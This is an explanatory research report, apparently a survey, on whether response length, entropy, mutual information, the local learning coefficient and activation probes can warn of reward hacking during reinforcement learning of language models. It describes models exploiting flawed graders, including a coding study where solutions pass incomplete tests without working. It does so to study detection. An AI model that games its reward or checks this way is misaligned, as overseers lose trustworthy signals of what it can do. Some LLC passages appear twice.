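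Liu and colleagues also found a reason for answers to lengthen that has nothing to do with reasoning. GRPO's original loss divides each rollout's contribution by its length, so each token in rollout $i$ has the weight

$$\frac{\hat{A}_i}{|o_i|},$$

where $\hat{A}_i$ is the advantage and $|o_i|$ the number of tokens. Take two wrong answers with an advantage of −1, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000. The loss pushes down each token of the short answer with a weight of 0.01 and each token of the long answer with a weight of 0.001. Long wrong answers therefore get off lightly, and the model's wrong answers drift longer. Among correct answers the same division favors short ones, so the net effect depends on how often the model fails.

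Dr. GRPO, a corrected version of GRPO, removes the division by length and the division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a comparison of the two methods on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, length rose along with reward under both, so the bias does not explain all of the growth. But when reward began to level off, answers kept getting longer under GRPO, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. Wrong answers to test questions were also substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO.

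*RL in Name Only?* (2025) explains the bias the same way and supports this explanation by comparing two simpler training methods. Training on both correct and incorrect answers produced longer outputs than training on correct answers alone. Liu and colleagues examined five open-source implementations of PPO, an older training method, and found the division by length in all of them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends Dr. GRPO when answers get longer while accuracy stays flat. A developer could mistake this pattern for an early sign of a new behavior when it often comes from a flaw in the loss.

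### Where "wait" comes from

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. They counted a model as using the word if "wait" appeared at least 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens of its output. In 18 runs, researchers had applied reinforcement learning directly to base models that did not use the word. Accuracy on mathematics rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but 17 of the 18 trained models still did not use it. One model with 32 billion parameters wrote "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens after training, although its accuracy had risen from 10.8 to 91.4 percent. Part of that rise occurred because the base model scored low with the prompt format used.

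The exception started from Qwen3-4B-Base, which produced the word once in 434,190 tokens before training and 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens afterwards. Kou and colleagues suspect that pretraining had left the word latent in this model.

In most cases, models learned the word "wait" from training data. OLMo-3, an open model with published intermediate checkpoints, wrote it at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens during pretraining and 4.03 times after mid-training, a later stage whose data included reasoning traces. Its developers' reinforcement learning then raised the rate from 4.9 to a peak of 17.0 at step 1,900. When Kou and colleagues trained the same base model for 400 steps with their own GRPO recipe, the rate instead ended 19% below its starting value.

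Another experiment began by fine-tuning a small mathematics model on 512 solutions full of "wait", until it wrote the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of GRPO, it never wrote the word in three million tokens. Accuracy rose from 41.0 to 77.6 percent, while the average answer shrank from 2,466 to 767 tokens. Answers shrank partly because almost half of the fine-tuned model's answers hit a limit of 3,072 tokens and received no reward. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, "wait" still almost disappeared. So a model can become much better at mathematics while its answers get shorter and its most visible sign of reflection disappears.

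Reflection is hard to measure, and counting words associated with it doesn't measure it directly. Kou and colleagues had human annotators and two language models label a sample of 60 sentences from OLMo-3 before and after reinforcement learning. The rate of real revisions rose from 1.3 to 15.9 percent according to the human labels, but fell from 26.0 to 12.9 percent according to one language model's labels. A language model that can get the direction of change wrong can't be relied on to date the onset of reflection.

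None of these studies includes a case where length rose before a new behavior appeared. In R1-Zero, length and reflection rose together, so length was at best a coincident signal. This was partly to be expected, because a model that rechecks its work writes more. Length also rose because of the loss alone, and it fell in a run where accuracy nearly doubled.

### Entropy as a predictor of accuracy

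The claims about entropy are more precise. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models, with half a billion to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming. When they did nothing to maintain entropy, it fell steeply while accuracy climbed. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 updates accounted for 73 percent of the fall in entropy and 76 percent of the gain in accuracy. In every run, the two followed the relation

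$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b,$$

where $R$ is accuracy on held-out problems and $a$ and $b$ are fitted numbers. Since $e^H$ is the effective number of choices, this is a straight line, and $a$ is the accuracy that the model gains for each choice it gives up. At zero entropy, $e^H = 1$ and accuracy reaches its ceiling, $b - a$.

Suppose accuracy is 30 percent when entropy is 0.6 and 36 percent when entropy has fallen to 0.4. Then

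$$a = \frac{0.36-0.30}{e^{0.6}-e^{0.4}} \approx 0.18, \qquad b \approx 0.63,$$

and the ceiling is about 45 percent. At an entropy of 0.1, the model should already have reached 43 percent, so it has little left to gain.

Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps of models in the Qwen2.5 family and predicted accuracy over the next 200. The average error was 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. At the final step, the errors were 0.5 and 1.9 points, respectively. The fitted values of $a$ and $b$ also changed smoothly with model size, so smaller models could be used to make forecasts for larger ones.

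These errors are small, but the formula relates accuracy to entropy and does not include the training step. It therefore cannot give a lead time, and forecasting accuracy at step 200 requires the entropy at step 200. Only the accuracy ceiling can be predicted without later measurements. Cui and colleagues chose tasks with checkable answers to avoid reward hacking, so their runs provide no evidence on whether entropy changes before hacking begins. They caution that the relation may not be universal, because other groups have seen different entropy patterns.

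Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, found that the relationship between entropy and accuracy depends on the task. If accuracy followed the formula, it would rise whenever entropy fell, and their rank correlation within a run would be −1. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone and measured a correlation of −0.89 on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and +0.63 on IF-Eval, a test of following instructions. On five mathematics benchmarks it ranged from −0.15 to +0.42. The correlation on IF-Eval changed from +0.63 to −0.32 when they counted whether the model succeeded at least once in 64 attempts instead of how often it succeeded.

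They then added a bonus to the training objective that applied whenever entropy fell below its starting value. Entropy dropped at first, recovered, and then fluctuated around that value, while accuracy on a mathematics competition kept rising and passed that of the ordinary run. Cui and colleagues restrict their relation to runs without such interventions, so this result doesn't contradict them, but it does mean that a model can improve without a lasting fall in entropy.

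Entropy can also collapse without a collapse in performance. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), one training method drove entropy close to zero early on, which would have set off a low-entropy alarm and kept it on. Its seven-billion-parameter model still solved 71.0 percent of a standard set of mathematics problems, compared with 77.2 percent for the best method.

### Reasoning that no longer depends on the prompt

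An alarm for falling entropy can also miss a real failure. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) trained models as agents on multi-turn tasks such as puzzles, web shopping and programming. In many runs, the model's reasoning turned into boilerplate that varied from sample to sample but hardly depended on the task it was given. They call this template collapse.

They explain it with an identity from information theory. If $X$ is the prompt and $Z$ the reasoning, then

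$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X).$$

$H(Z)$ is the total variety of the reasoning across all prompts. $H(Z \mid X)$ is the variety among answers to the same prompt, and logged entropy roughly tracks it. The mutual information, $I(X;Z)$, is how much one can infer about the prompt from the reasoning.

Suppose a model has two equally likely lines of reasoning for each of four prompts, and all eight are different. The variety within a prompt is $\ln 2 = 0.69$, and the mutual information is $\ln 4 = 1.39$. If the model starts to use the same two lines of reasoning for every prompt, the variety within a prompt stays at 0.69, but the mutual information falls to zero.

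Reasoning is too varied for mutual information to be calculated exactly, so Wang and colleagues use a matching test. For each piece of reasoning in a batch, they compute how likely the model would be to write it after each of the batch's prompts, then check whether the prompt that actually produced it gives the highest likelihood. With 64 prompts, random guessing would be right 1.6 percent of the time, and the test does no better on a fully collapsed model.

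The paper attributes the collapse to prompts on which all attempts earn similar rewards. These prompts provide little learning signal, but the regularization terms, which keep the model's outputs varied and the model close to its starting point, still apply equally to every prompt. Training on the prompts with the most varied rewards raised a three-billion-parameter model's peak success rate on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, from 12.9 to 28.9 percent.

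Across runs with different settings, the best version of the mutual-information measure had a modest rank correlation of +0.39 with task success. This was clearly better than the entropy measures, whose correlations were between −0.11 and −0.14.

The more interesting result for forecasting is that mutual information fell before task success did, while entropy stayed high. Wang and colleagues call this an early warning signal, and it fits that description better than anything else in this section. However, they don't report a lead time in steps, an alarm threshold fixed in advance, or a rate of false alarms in healthy runs.

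Response length was less useful. Reasoning got shorter in all eight settings the paper plotted, which the paper interprets as a sign of template collapse. But one of the eight was a Sokoban run with the paper's remedy, so shorter reasoning did not distinguish the treated run from the untreated one. The trend was also the opposite of R1-Zero's, where answers got longer as the model improved.

Mutual information might detect reward hacking that uses the same exploit on every problem, since the answers would become less specific to the prompt, but it might miss exploits tailored to each problem. Nobody seems to have tested this. The matching test is also an average over the batch, so a hack in one rollout per thousand could change its result by at most 0.1 percentage points.

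### Evidence on timing

No published experiment seems to have logged response length or entropy alongside a labelled rate of reward hacking and tested which changed first. The lead time and false-alarm rate of both signals are therefore unknown for hacking. The closest evidence comes from runs whose accuracy stalled or collapsed, and in most of them the signal changed at the same time as accuracy did.

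*Not All Entropy Is Equal* reports the most severe collapse, in which a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 60.8 percent at step 3,600 to 0.2 percent at step 4,000 and did not recover. Over the same steps, its answers began to reach the token limit, and the share with a correctly formatted final answer fell from 95.2 to 1.0 percent. A developer monitoring length would have noticed the collapse, but there is no sign that length changed early enough to predict it. The run used one of the two methods that Cui and colleagues designed to keep entropy from collapsing.

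Entropy has a similar record. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned for too many passes before reinforcement learning. Between steps 50 and 200, its entropy fell by 62 percent and the share of problems it solved at least once in ten attempts fell by 67 percent. In *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025), entropy had largely run out after about 175 steps of ordinary GRPO, and test scores stopped improving at about the same time.

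*CE-GPPO* (2025) provides better evidence that entropy could serve as a warning. In one setting, a 1.5-billion-parameter model got worse quickly once its entropy fell below a certain level. Using this as an alarm would require setting the threshold in advance and testing it on runs that stay healthy. The method that reached near-zero entropy and still solved 71 percent of its problems suggests that such a threshold would produce false alarms.

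Zhu and colleagues calculated an entropy score from failed attempts. It predicted newly solved problems rather than hacks, and did so at most a few steps in advance.

Entropy may be more useful for finding rare hacks than for forecasting them. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) reports that rare solutions tend to appear with higher entropy during training. Reading the highest-entropy rollouts in a batch might therefore reveal a hack well before it affected the average, but it would miss any hack that the model wrote with confidence.

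Nobody knows in advance in which direction a hack will move response length or entropy. Hard-coding a few answers makes a program shorter, while replacing the official tests adds code. An alarm for an unknown hack therefore has to react to both rises and falls, which makes false alarms more likely.

The labelled SimHack runs could provide a first test, since at least one recipe seems never to have reached onset. If the planned release includes the rollout text, anyone could check whether mean length shifted before onset and whether it also shifted in runs that never reached onset. Testing entropy would also require the token probabilities.

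### Ordinary changes that would set off the alarm

Many routine adjustments to a training recipe move length or entropy by more than a rare hack could. Clipping is the best understood of these. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives how an update to one token changes the entropy $H$. To a good approximation, rewarding a token of probability $\pi$ raises entropy when $\pi < e^{-H}$ and lowers it when $\pi > e^{-H}$. Penalizing the token does the opposite.

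In the first example above, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the dividing line is $e^{-1.04} = 0.35$. Rewarding the most likely token lowers entropy, and rewarding either of the others raises it. Sampling mostly produces likely tokens, so entropy usually falls in training. Cui and colleagues had reached a similar qualitative conclusion. But when Hao and colleagues checked Cui's estimate of how entropy changes from step to step, its rank correlation with the real changes was only 0.04 to 0.08, compared with 0.61 to 0.72 for the newer formula.

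The upper clipping limit mostly restrains rare tokens, which raise entropy when rewarded. With the usual limit of 20 percent, a rewarded token with a probability of 0.01 gets no further push from the current batch once it passes 0.012. A token with a probability of 0.9 never reaches the limit, because 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1. When Jin and colleagues raised the upper limit from 20 to 28 percent, entropy rose during training instead of collapsing. Entropy collapsed further when they loosened the lower limit by the same amount.

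Raising the upper limit also lets a rare rewarded hack grow faster. A rise in entropy after such a change isn't evidence of hacking, but the change may still have made hacking more likely.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) shows that entropy can change for reasons unrelated to what the reward favors. The researchers used random rewards, which favor no behavior, and entropy still rose in a seven-billion-parameter model when they turned clipping off.

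Other settings have effects of similar size. Jin and colleagues found that more updates per batch made entropy rise or fall faster, depending on which way it was already moving, and that less varied training data made it fall further. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reports that a larger entropy bonus prevented the collapse and improved test results. Cui and colleagues published code for their methods with verl, a software library for reinforcement learning. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), one of the methods kept entropy more than ten times higher than ordinary GRPO did, while answers grew steadily longer. Both the high entropy and the growing length would have triggered warnings, although the run ended with better test scores than the baseline.

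Temperature controls how randomly the model samples, and it can change the logged entropy without any change to the model. For the distribution above, with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.6 changes the probabilities to about 0.999, 0.0005 and 0.0005. The entropy of the adjusted distribution falls from 0.112 to 0.008. In *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), a method with its own temperature setting kept entropy constant throughout training when that setting was high. Sampling temperature can also change how often the model uses particular words. When Kou and colleagues sampled the final OLMo-3 checkpoint at a temperature of 0.6 instead of 1, it wrote "wait" about six times as often.

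If answers that reach the length limit earn no reward, as in the experiment that planted "wait", training favors shorter answers regardless of content. Raising the limit removes that pressure, so answers may get longer without any new behavior.

Entropy also depends on the starting model. *Stage-1 Controls the Entropy Regime, Not the Outcome* (2026) compares two ways of preparing a model for reinforcement learning, one of which gave an initial entropy five to eight times higher than the other. A fixed threshold could not suit both. A developer could instead compare each run only with earlier runs of the same recipe, but this would take extra work, because someone would first have to produce enough of those runs and check that they contained no hacking.

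Each combines a push toward lower loss, a pull back toward the checkpoint, and random noise. The estimate is

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\text{average loss along the walk} - \text{loss at the checkpoint}\big),$$

where $n\beta$ sets the strength of the push relative to the noise. In an ordinary curved direction, the noise raises the average loss by about $1/(2n\beta)$, so each such direction adds one half to the estimate, as the definition requires.

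Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, describe three ways the estimate can go wrong in reinforcement learning. The sampler may find settings better than the checkpoint, in which case it is training the model further. It may drift to networks that behave like generic bad policies, where rewards carry little information. If the pull toward the checkpoint is too strong, the sampler hardly moves, and the estimate is mostly noise. Tuning can't remove a further limitation, which is that the theory applies at a local minimum, where no small change to the parameters helps. A model in the middle of a rapid change is unlikely to be at one, so the estimates are hardest to interpret when a developer would most want them.

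*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tested the estimator on models whose LLC is known from theory. For a linear network with 100 inputs and a bottleneck of width $r$, the LLC should be $100r - 0.5r^2$. The curve fitted to the estimates had the right shape, but its coefficients were 13 and 14 percent too small. For polynomials, the estimates fell below the theoretical value of half the parameter count. The sampler probably could not distinguish nearly flat directions from flat ones, since $x^{100}$ is never larger than $10^{-30}$ when $x$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Lakkapragada instead suggests that different polynomials can coincide on this narrow range of inputs, but two different polynomials can't agree on a whole interval. The sampler's step size varied by a factor of 300 across his five small experiments,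 so settings that work for one network can't simply be reused on another.

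## The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) describes how far a model's parameters can move before the model gets worse at its training task. Unlike response length and entropy, which describe the model's output, the LLC comes with a mathematical theory of why a model should sometimes change abruptly.

### Flat directions and effective complexity

A neural network can compute the same function with many different parameter settings. For example, many networks contain units that pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Doubling the weight into such a unit and halving the weight out of it does not change the output, so the loss (the model's error on its training task) stays the same. Such a change moves the parameters in a flat direction.

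Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed from algebraic geometry, measures flatness by volume. Take a solution $w^*$, and let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is at most $\varepsilon$ higher. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks,

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\ln \varepsilon)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC, and the $m$ in the logarithmic factor is a whole number. When $\varepsilon$ is small, that factor and the constant $c$ matter much less than $\lambda$.

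If a model has two parameters and its loss is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the settings within the tolerance fill a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$. Making the tolerance 100 times stricter shrinks the area 100-fold, so $\lambda = 1$. If the loss is $w_1^2$ alone, $w_2$ is a flat direction and the settings fill a strip of width $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The same change in tolerance then shrinks the area only tenfold, so $\lambda = 1/2$. In simple cases like these, each direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds one half to the LLC, a direction in which it rises as $w^4$ adds a quarter, and a flat direction adds nothing. Twice the LLC is therefore a kind of effective parameter count, and a solution with a low LLC is simple in the sense that few of its parameters need precise values.

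### Why a learner might switch suddenly

The theory concerns a Bayesian learner, which spreads weight over all parameter settings according to how well they fit $n$ observations. The total weight of a region depends on its fit and its volume. A loss of $L$ contributes a factor $e^{-nL}$. Differences in loss much smaller than $1/n$ barely matter at this sample size, so the region's useful volume is roughly $V(1/n)$, or $n^{-\lambda}$. Multiplying the two factors and taking the negative logarithm gives the free energy,

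$$F = nL + \lambda \ln n,$$

and the region with the lowest free energy has the most weight.

Because $n$ grows faster than $\ln n$, a simple solution with a higher loss can be favored over a complex one when there is little data, but not once there is enough. If the complex solution's loss is 0.01 lower and its LLC is 5 higher, the two tie when $0.01n = 5\ln n$, at about $n = 4{,}170$.

| Observations | Share of the weight on the complex solution |
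|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.004% |
| 3,500 | 0.3% |
| 4,000 | 19% |
| 4,170 | 50% |
| 4,500 | 95% |
| 5,000 | 99.9% |

Neither solution changes between 3,500 and 4,500 observations. The complex one still goes from negligible to dominant, because a steady change in the free-energy gap produces an exponential change in the weights. (The table ignores smaller terms, including how much weight each region had before any data.)

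This formula is hard to use as a forecast because the critical $n$ depends on the loss and LLC of both solutions, and a developer with a checkpoint can measure only the solution the model is in now. The result is also sensitive to errors. If the LLC gap were 6 instead of 5, the switch would come at about 5,125. Finally, $n$ counts observations in an idealized Bayesian calculation, whereas real training follows one path through parameter space. Nobody has worked out in general how $n$ relates to training steps.

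### Measuring it at a checkpoint

Computing volumes in a space with millions of dimensions is hopeless, so researchers estimate the LLC by random sampling, with a method from Lau and colleagues (2025). Starting at the checkpoint, the sampler takes many small steps. Each combines a push toward lower loss, a pull back toward the checkpoint, and random noise. The estimate is

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\text{average loss along the walk} - \text{loss at the checkpoint}\big),$$

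where $n\beta$ sets the strength of the push relative to the noise. In an ordinary curved direction, the noise raises the average loss by about $1/(2n\beta)$, so each such direction adds one half to the estimate, as the definition requires.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways the sampling can go wrong in reinforcement learning. The sampler may find parameters that perform better than the checkpoint's, which means it is training the model further. It may drift to networks that behave like generic bad policies, where rewards carry little information. If the pull toward the checkpoint is too strong, the sampler hardly moves and the estimate is mostly noise. Another limitation, which tuning can't remove, is that the theory applies at a local minimum, where no small change to the parameters helps.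 A model in the middle of a rapid change is unlikely to be at one, so the estimates are hardest to interpret when a developer would most want them.

*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tested the estimator on models for which theory gives the LLC. For a linear network with 100 inputs and a bottleneck of width $r$, the LLC should be $100r - 0.5r^2$. The curve fitted to the estimates had the right shape, but its coefficients were 13 and 14 percent too small. For polynomials, the estimates fell below the theoretical value of half the parameter count. This is probably because the sampler could not distinguish a nearly flat direction from a flat one, since $x^{100}$ is never larger than $10^{-30}$ when $x$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The paper instead suggests that different polynomials could coincide on the narrow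 range of inputs, but two different polynomials can't agree on a whole interval. The sampler's step size also varied by a factor of 300 across five small experiments, so settings that work for one network may not work for another.

Estimating the local learning coefficient takes a lot of compute. Elliott and colleagues ran five walks of 6,000 steps for each checkpoint, with 4,800 game levels per step, or 144 million levels per checkpoint. By comparison, the entire eight-billion-parameter run of Khatri and colleagues used fewer than six million rollouts. Shorter walks with smaller batches would take less compute but give noisier estimates. The estimates are already noisier in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning, which is why Elliott and colleagues used five walks instead of the usual four.

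### A mouse, a corner and some cheese

Elliott and colleagues, most of them at the research organization Timaeus and one at the University of Oxford, extended the theory to reinforcement learning. They replaced loss with regret, which is the best achievable average return minus the return of the current policy. In reinforcement learning a policy also influences the data it learns from. They handled this by reweighting each recorded episode according to how likely the policy under consideration would have been to produce it. Their proof covers problems in which an optimal policy almost always gets the optimal return, as it does when actions have fixed results. The free energy keeps its form, with regret $G$ in place of loss:

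$$F = nG + \lambda \ln n.$$

Elliott and colleagues tested the theory on a mouse in an 11 × 11 grid. The mouse could move up, down, left or right, and an episode ended when it reached the cheese or ran out of time. The return was $\gamma^{T-1}$ if it reached the cheese after $T$ moves, so with $\gamma$ below 1, shorter routes gave higher returns. In a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes the cheese was equally likely to be anywhere, and in the rest it was in the top-left corner. A convolutional network chose the moves. There are only 14,520 arrangements of mouse and cheese, so they could calculate regret exactly, which nobody can do for a language model.

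With intermediate values of $\alpha$, training typically went through three phases. At first the mouse moved up or left with equal probability, wherever it was. Then it took a shortest path to the corner, passing through the cheese if the cheese lay on the way. Finally it went straight to the cheese. The second policy looks competent even though it aims for the corner rather than the cheese, because it is optimal whenever the cheese is in the corner. It fails only when the cheese is somewhere the mouse would not pass.

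Regret stayed roughly level within each phase and fell quickly between phases. The LLC estimate rose as regret fell, a pattern that Elliott and colleagues call "opposing staircases". In the first version of the paper, from January 2026, the average LLC over 23 runs was 31 in phase one, 107 in phase two and 562 in phase three. A revised version, with slightly different settings, gives 28, 126 and 329. The order matches the theory in both versions, but the size of the last increase evidently depends a good deal on the settings.

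The revised estimates used $n\beta = 1{,}000$. An LLC of 329 therefore means that the sampled networks had an average regret 0.33 above the checkpoint's, which is a big drop in performance in a game where the highest possible return is 1. The estimates reflect how fragile a policy is, but they describe a wide neighborhood around the checkpoint, whereas the theory defines the LLC as a limit for ever smaller changes in regret.

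Elliott and colleagues checked whether the LLC was simply regret on another scale, and found that the averages for the three phases did not lie on a straight line ($p \approx 0.0001$ over 23 runs). The LLC also did not track the overall size of the weights, which grew steadily rather than in steps.

### Whether the LLC moved first

Elliott and colleagues describe the LLC and regret as changing together and report no lead time, so on this evidence the LLC is a coincident signal.

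A lead of a few checkpoints would have been hard to establish anyway, because it could appear or vanish depending on the cutoff for entering a phase. A policy counted as having entered a phase when its distance from the ideal version of that phase fell below 15 percent of the maximum. With a cutoff of 8.5 percent, the number of checkpoints between the first two phases grew by 43 percent.

Within phases two and three, the LLC also declined gradually while the policy hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as training settling into simpler versions of the same policy. A monitor that flagged any change in the LLC would have raised false alarms during these declines, but one that flagged only sharp rises would not have.

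The same paper contains a much simpler predictor. Elliott and colleagues fitted the number of training steps before the move from phase one to phase two with

$$-180.2 + 687.9\,\alpha + \frac{15.1}{1-\gamma}.$$

For $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\gamma = 0.98$ this gives 988 steps, and the formula was off by at most 9.1 percent. That error was measured on the runs used to fit the formula, so it doesn't show how well the formula predicts new runs. Still, the formula needs only two numbers that the experimenter chose before training, and an LLC alarm would have to do better to justify using 144 million levels per checkpoint.

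On episodes with the cheese always in the corner, the LLC often distinguished the policies of phases two and three, even though both have zero regret. Estimated on these episodes alone, the LLC averaged 45, 103 and 246 in the three phases in the first version of the paper, and the move to phase three frequently appeared as a spike or a sudden change of slope. A developer who tested the mouse only on these episodes would see perfect performance in both phases, but could notice from the LLC that something had changed inside the network.

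Regret on the full set of episodes was falling during the same transition, so this doesn't show that the LLC moved early. A broader test would have directly shown what the change in the LLC indicated from a restricted set of episodes. The LLC was also much noisier on the restricted set. Its reported spread in phase three is 149. If that is a standard deviation, as its symbol suggests, a reading one standard deviation below the phase-three average would be 97, which is below the phase-two average. A developer with a single reading from a single run could easily miss the change.

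### Grokking and stages of development

Most of the other evidence comes from supervised learning, much of it from studies of grokking. In grokking, a network memorizes its training examples early, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then abruptly starts to generalize. The usual task is addition modulo a prime number.

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 53 with 100 random seeds. On average, the LLC rose, peaked before the network generalized, and then fell, while training accuracy barely changed. The LLC closely followed the loss on held-out examples, even though they estimated it from training data alone.

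This comes closer to a forecast than anything in the gridworld. However, nobody can recognize a peak until the curve has turned down, and the main results include neither a lead time in steps nor a false-alarm count. An older measure of curvature, the trace of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, also peaked before generalization and stayed closely aligned with the LLC until the transition was over. After that, the LLC kept falling while the trace rose. So even if the peak is a usable warning, detecting it may not require singular learning theory.

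The study's theory fits its measurements less well than its summary suggests. Cullen and colleagues describe grokking as a move from a memorizing solution with a high LLC to a generalizing one with a lower LLC. But for a network with $K$ hidden units learning addition modulo $p$, their formulas give an LLC of at most $pK/2$ for the memorizing solution and $(3p-1)K/2$, which is always larger, for the generalizing one. As they stand, the formulas therefore don't predict the fall in LLC that the experiment shows. They may not be comparable, because the memorizing formula assumes a frozen first layer. Cullen and colleagues also caution that a trained network can have a lower LLC than the generalizing formula gives, for instance if it effectively uses only some of its hidden units.

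Lakkapragada tested whether the time a network takes to grok, or go from memorization to generalization, depends exponentially on the change in free energy between the two, a hypothesis borrowed from the chemistry of reaction rates. Of 500 trained networks, 168 grokked. Among those, the relationship had the expected direction but explained little of the variation in grokking time. In a second test, on very small networks that go through several transitions, the direction of the relationship depended on the method used to identify transitions, and Lakkapragada called the result inconclusive.

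Even a strong relationship could not have been used to forecast the waiting time, because calculating the change in free energy requires the LLC after grokking, when the waiting time is already known. Lakkapragada calculated LLCs only for the networks that grokked, so the study could not test for false alarms among the 332 that never did.

Hoogland and colleagues (2025) set an important precedent for language models by tracking the LLC while training small transformers. According to Cullen and colleagues, changes in the LLC curve corresponded to the appearance of linguistic abilities, and the curves helped to show when certain circuits (groups of components that work together) started to form. This correspondence is useful for dividing a finished run into stages, but it is still detection after the fact unless someone fixes an alarm rule first and then applies it to new runs.

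The LLC also moves in different directions in these experiments. It rises in the gridworld and falls when a network groks. Both are consistent with the free-energy formula, which can favor a more complex solution if it lowers the loss, or a simpler one if the losses are equal. This makes the LLC harder to use as an alarm, because reward hacking could move it either way. Regret depends on the training reward, including its flaws, so a hack that earns more reward counts as an improvement. An elaborate hack could raise the LLC, and a crude shortcut that earns as much as doing the task properly could lower it.

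### From the gridworld to a language model

No one seems to have published a measurement of the LLC on a language model during reinforcement learning. Elliott and colleagues list this as future work.

Besides the compute it requires, the LLC would be harder to interpret for a language model than for the mouse. The mouse had one task and a handful of possible policies, so its LLC changed in two clear steps. A language model learns many things at once, so the steps in its LLC would probably overlap, and most of them would come from ordinary learning. Every transition in the gridworld was an improvement that the designers wanted, yet an alarm based on the LLC would have gone off each time.

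The estimate can also miss rare behavior, because it depends on average reward. Suppose one rollout in a thousand contains a hack, and small changes to the parameters remove it. Average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, then falls by at most 0.001. With $n\beta = 1{,}000$, this adds at most 1 to the LLC, which is less than the reported spread of 3.4 in the gridworld estimates for phase one, where they were most consistent.

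There is still a good argument for the theory. The LLC can be measured without specifying a behavior in advance, and in the gridworld it responded to a change that regret on the tested episodes did not show. The theory also gives developers a reason not to treat steady reward as a sign that later checkpoints will only refine what the model already does. According to the free-energy formula, a policy can persist for a long time because it is simple, and a quite different one can then replace it. Elliott and colleagues suggest that a preference for simple solutions may also contribute to reward hacking, though they have not tested this.

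The theory can explain an abrupt change without predicting when it will happen, and simpler explanations often fit just as well. The late jump that Sun and colleagues saw on their puzzles could be a switch between solutions, but a success rate that grew steadily from a very low level would produce much the same curve.

The experiment with cheese in the corner suggests a practical test. A developer could estimate the LLC only on problems that the model already solves every time. If the estimate jumped while reward on those problems stayed perfect, the model might have found another way to solve them. Other researchers have detected attention heads taking on different roles by estimating the LLC for one part of a transformer at a time, and this approach might help locate the change. The jump would count as a warning only if it came before the new method spread to other problems, and if nobody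 adjusted the sampler settings after seeing the result.

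## Questions and probes that look for a precursor inside the model

Other early signals, unlike the local learning coefficient, are based on a guess about what a model has to learn before it can hack. To exploit a flawed grader on purpose, a model probably needs to know whether its answer is right, what the grader checks, and where an answer can pass those checks without being right. If the model gains this knowledge before hacking becomes common, developers can test each checkpoint for it and treat it as a precursor, an earlier change that the later behavior depends on.

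In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) tested this idea during reinforcement learning. A proxy reward is the imperfect measure that training uses in place of the real goal.

### Asking every checkpoint about the same solutions

Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct was trained with GRPO on 3,200 programming problems. The reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete test program with three known loopholes. A complete set of tests, which training never used, showed whether a solution worked. A rollout counted as a hack if it passed at least 80 percent of the incomplete program's tests and less than 10 percent of the complete set. Onset, defined as the point at which hacks made up at least 25 percent of rollouts in two consecutive evaluations, came at about step 164.

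Beigi and colleagues divide the knowledge into three components, each with its own question. Correctness self-assessment concerns whether a solution does the intended task. Proxy recognition concerns whether a limited grader would accept it. Exploit reasoning is the ability to explain how a solution could pass the grader without doing the task.

They looked for each component in the reasoning the model wrote while solving training problems. They also showed every checkpoint the same finished solutions, without the test results, and asked it the three questions directly. Two other language models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored both kinds of text from 0 to 5. The direct questions elicited more exploit reasoning than appeared in the written reasoning, and about a third of what the questions elicited never appeared there at all.

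The remaining measurement used activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it reads. Beigi and colleagues recorded the activations $h$ at the last token of each direct question, before the model began to answer. For each component they then subtracted the average for low-marked answers (0 or 1) from the average for high-marked ones (4 or 5):

$$v = \bar h_{\text{high}} - \bar h_{\text{low}}, \qquad s = \frac{v \cdot h}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

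The score $s$ is how far a new activation lies along the direction of the vector $v$. In two dimensions, with averages of (3, 1) and (1, 1), $v$ would be their difference, (2, 0). An activation of (2.5, 4) from another checkpoint would then score 2.5, and changing its second coordinate would not affect the score. On held-out examples, $s$ ranked a high-marked answer above a lower-marked one 85 to 90 percent of the time.

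| | Step, from direct questions | Step, from activations |
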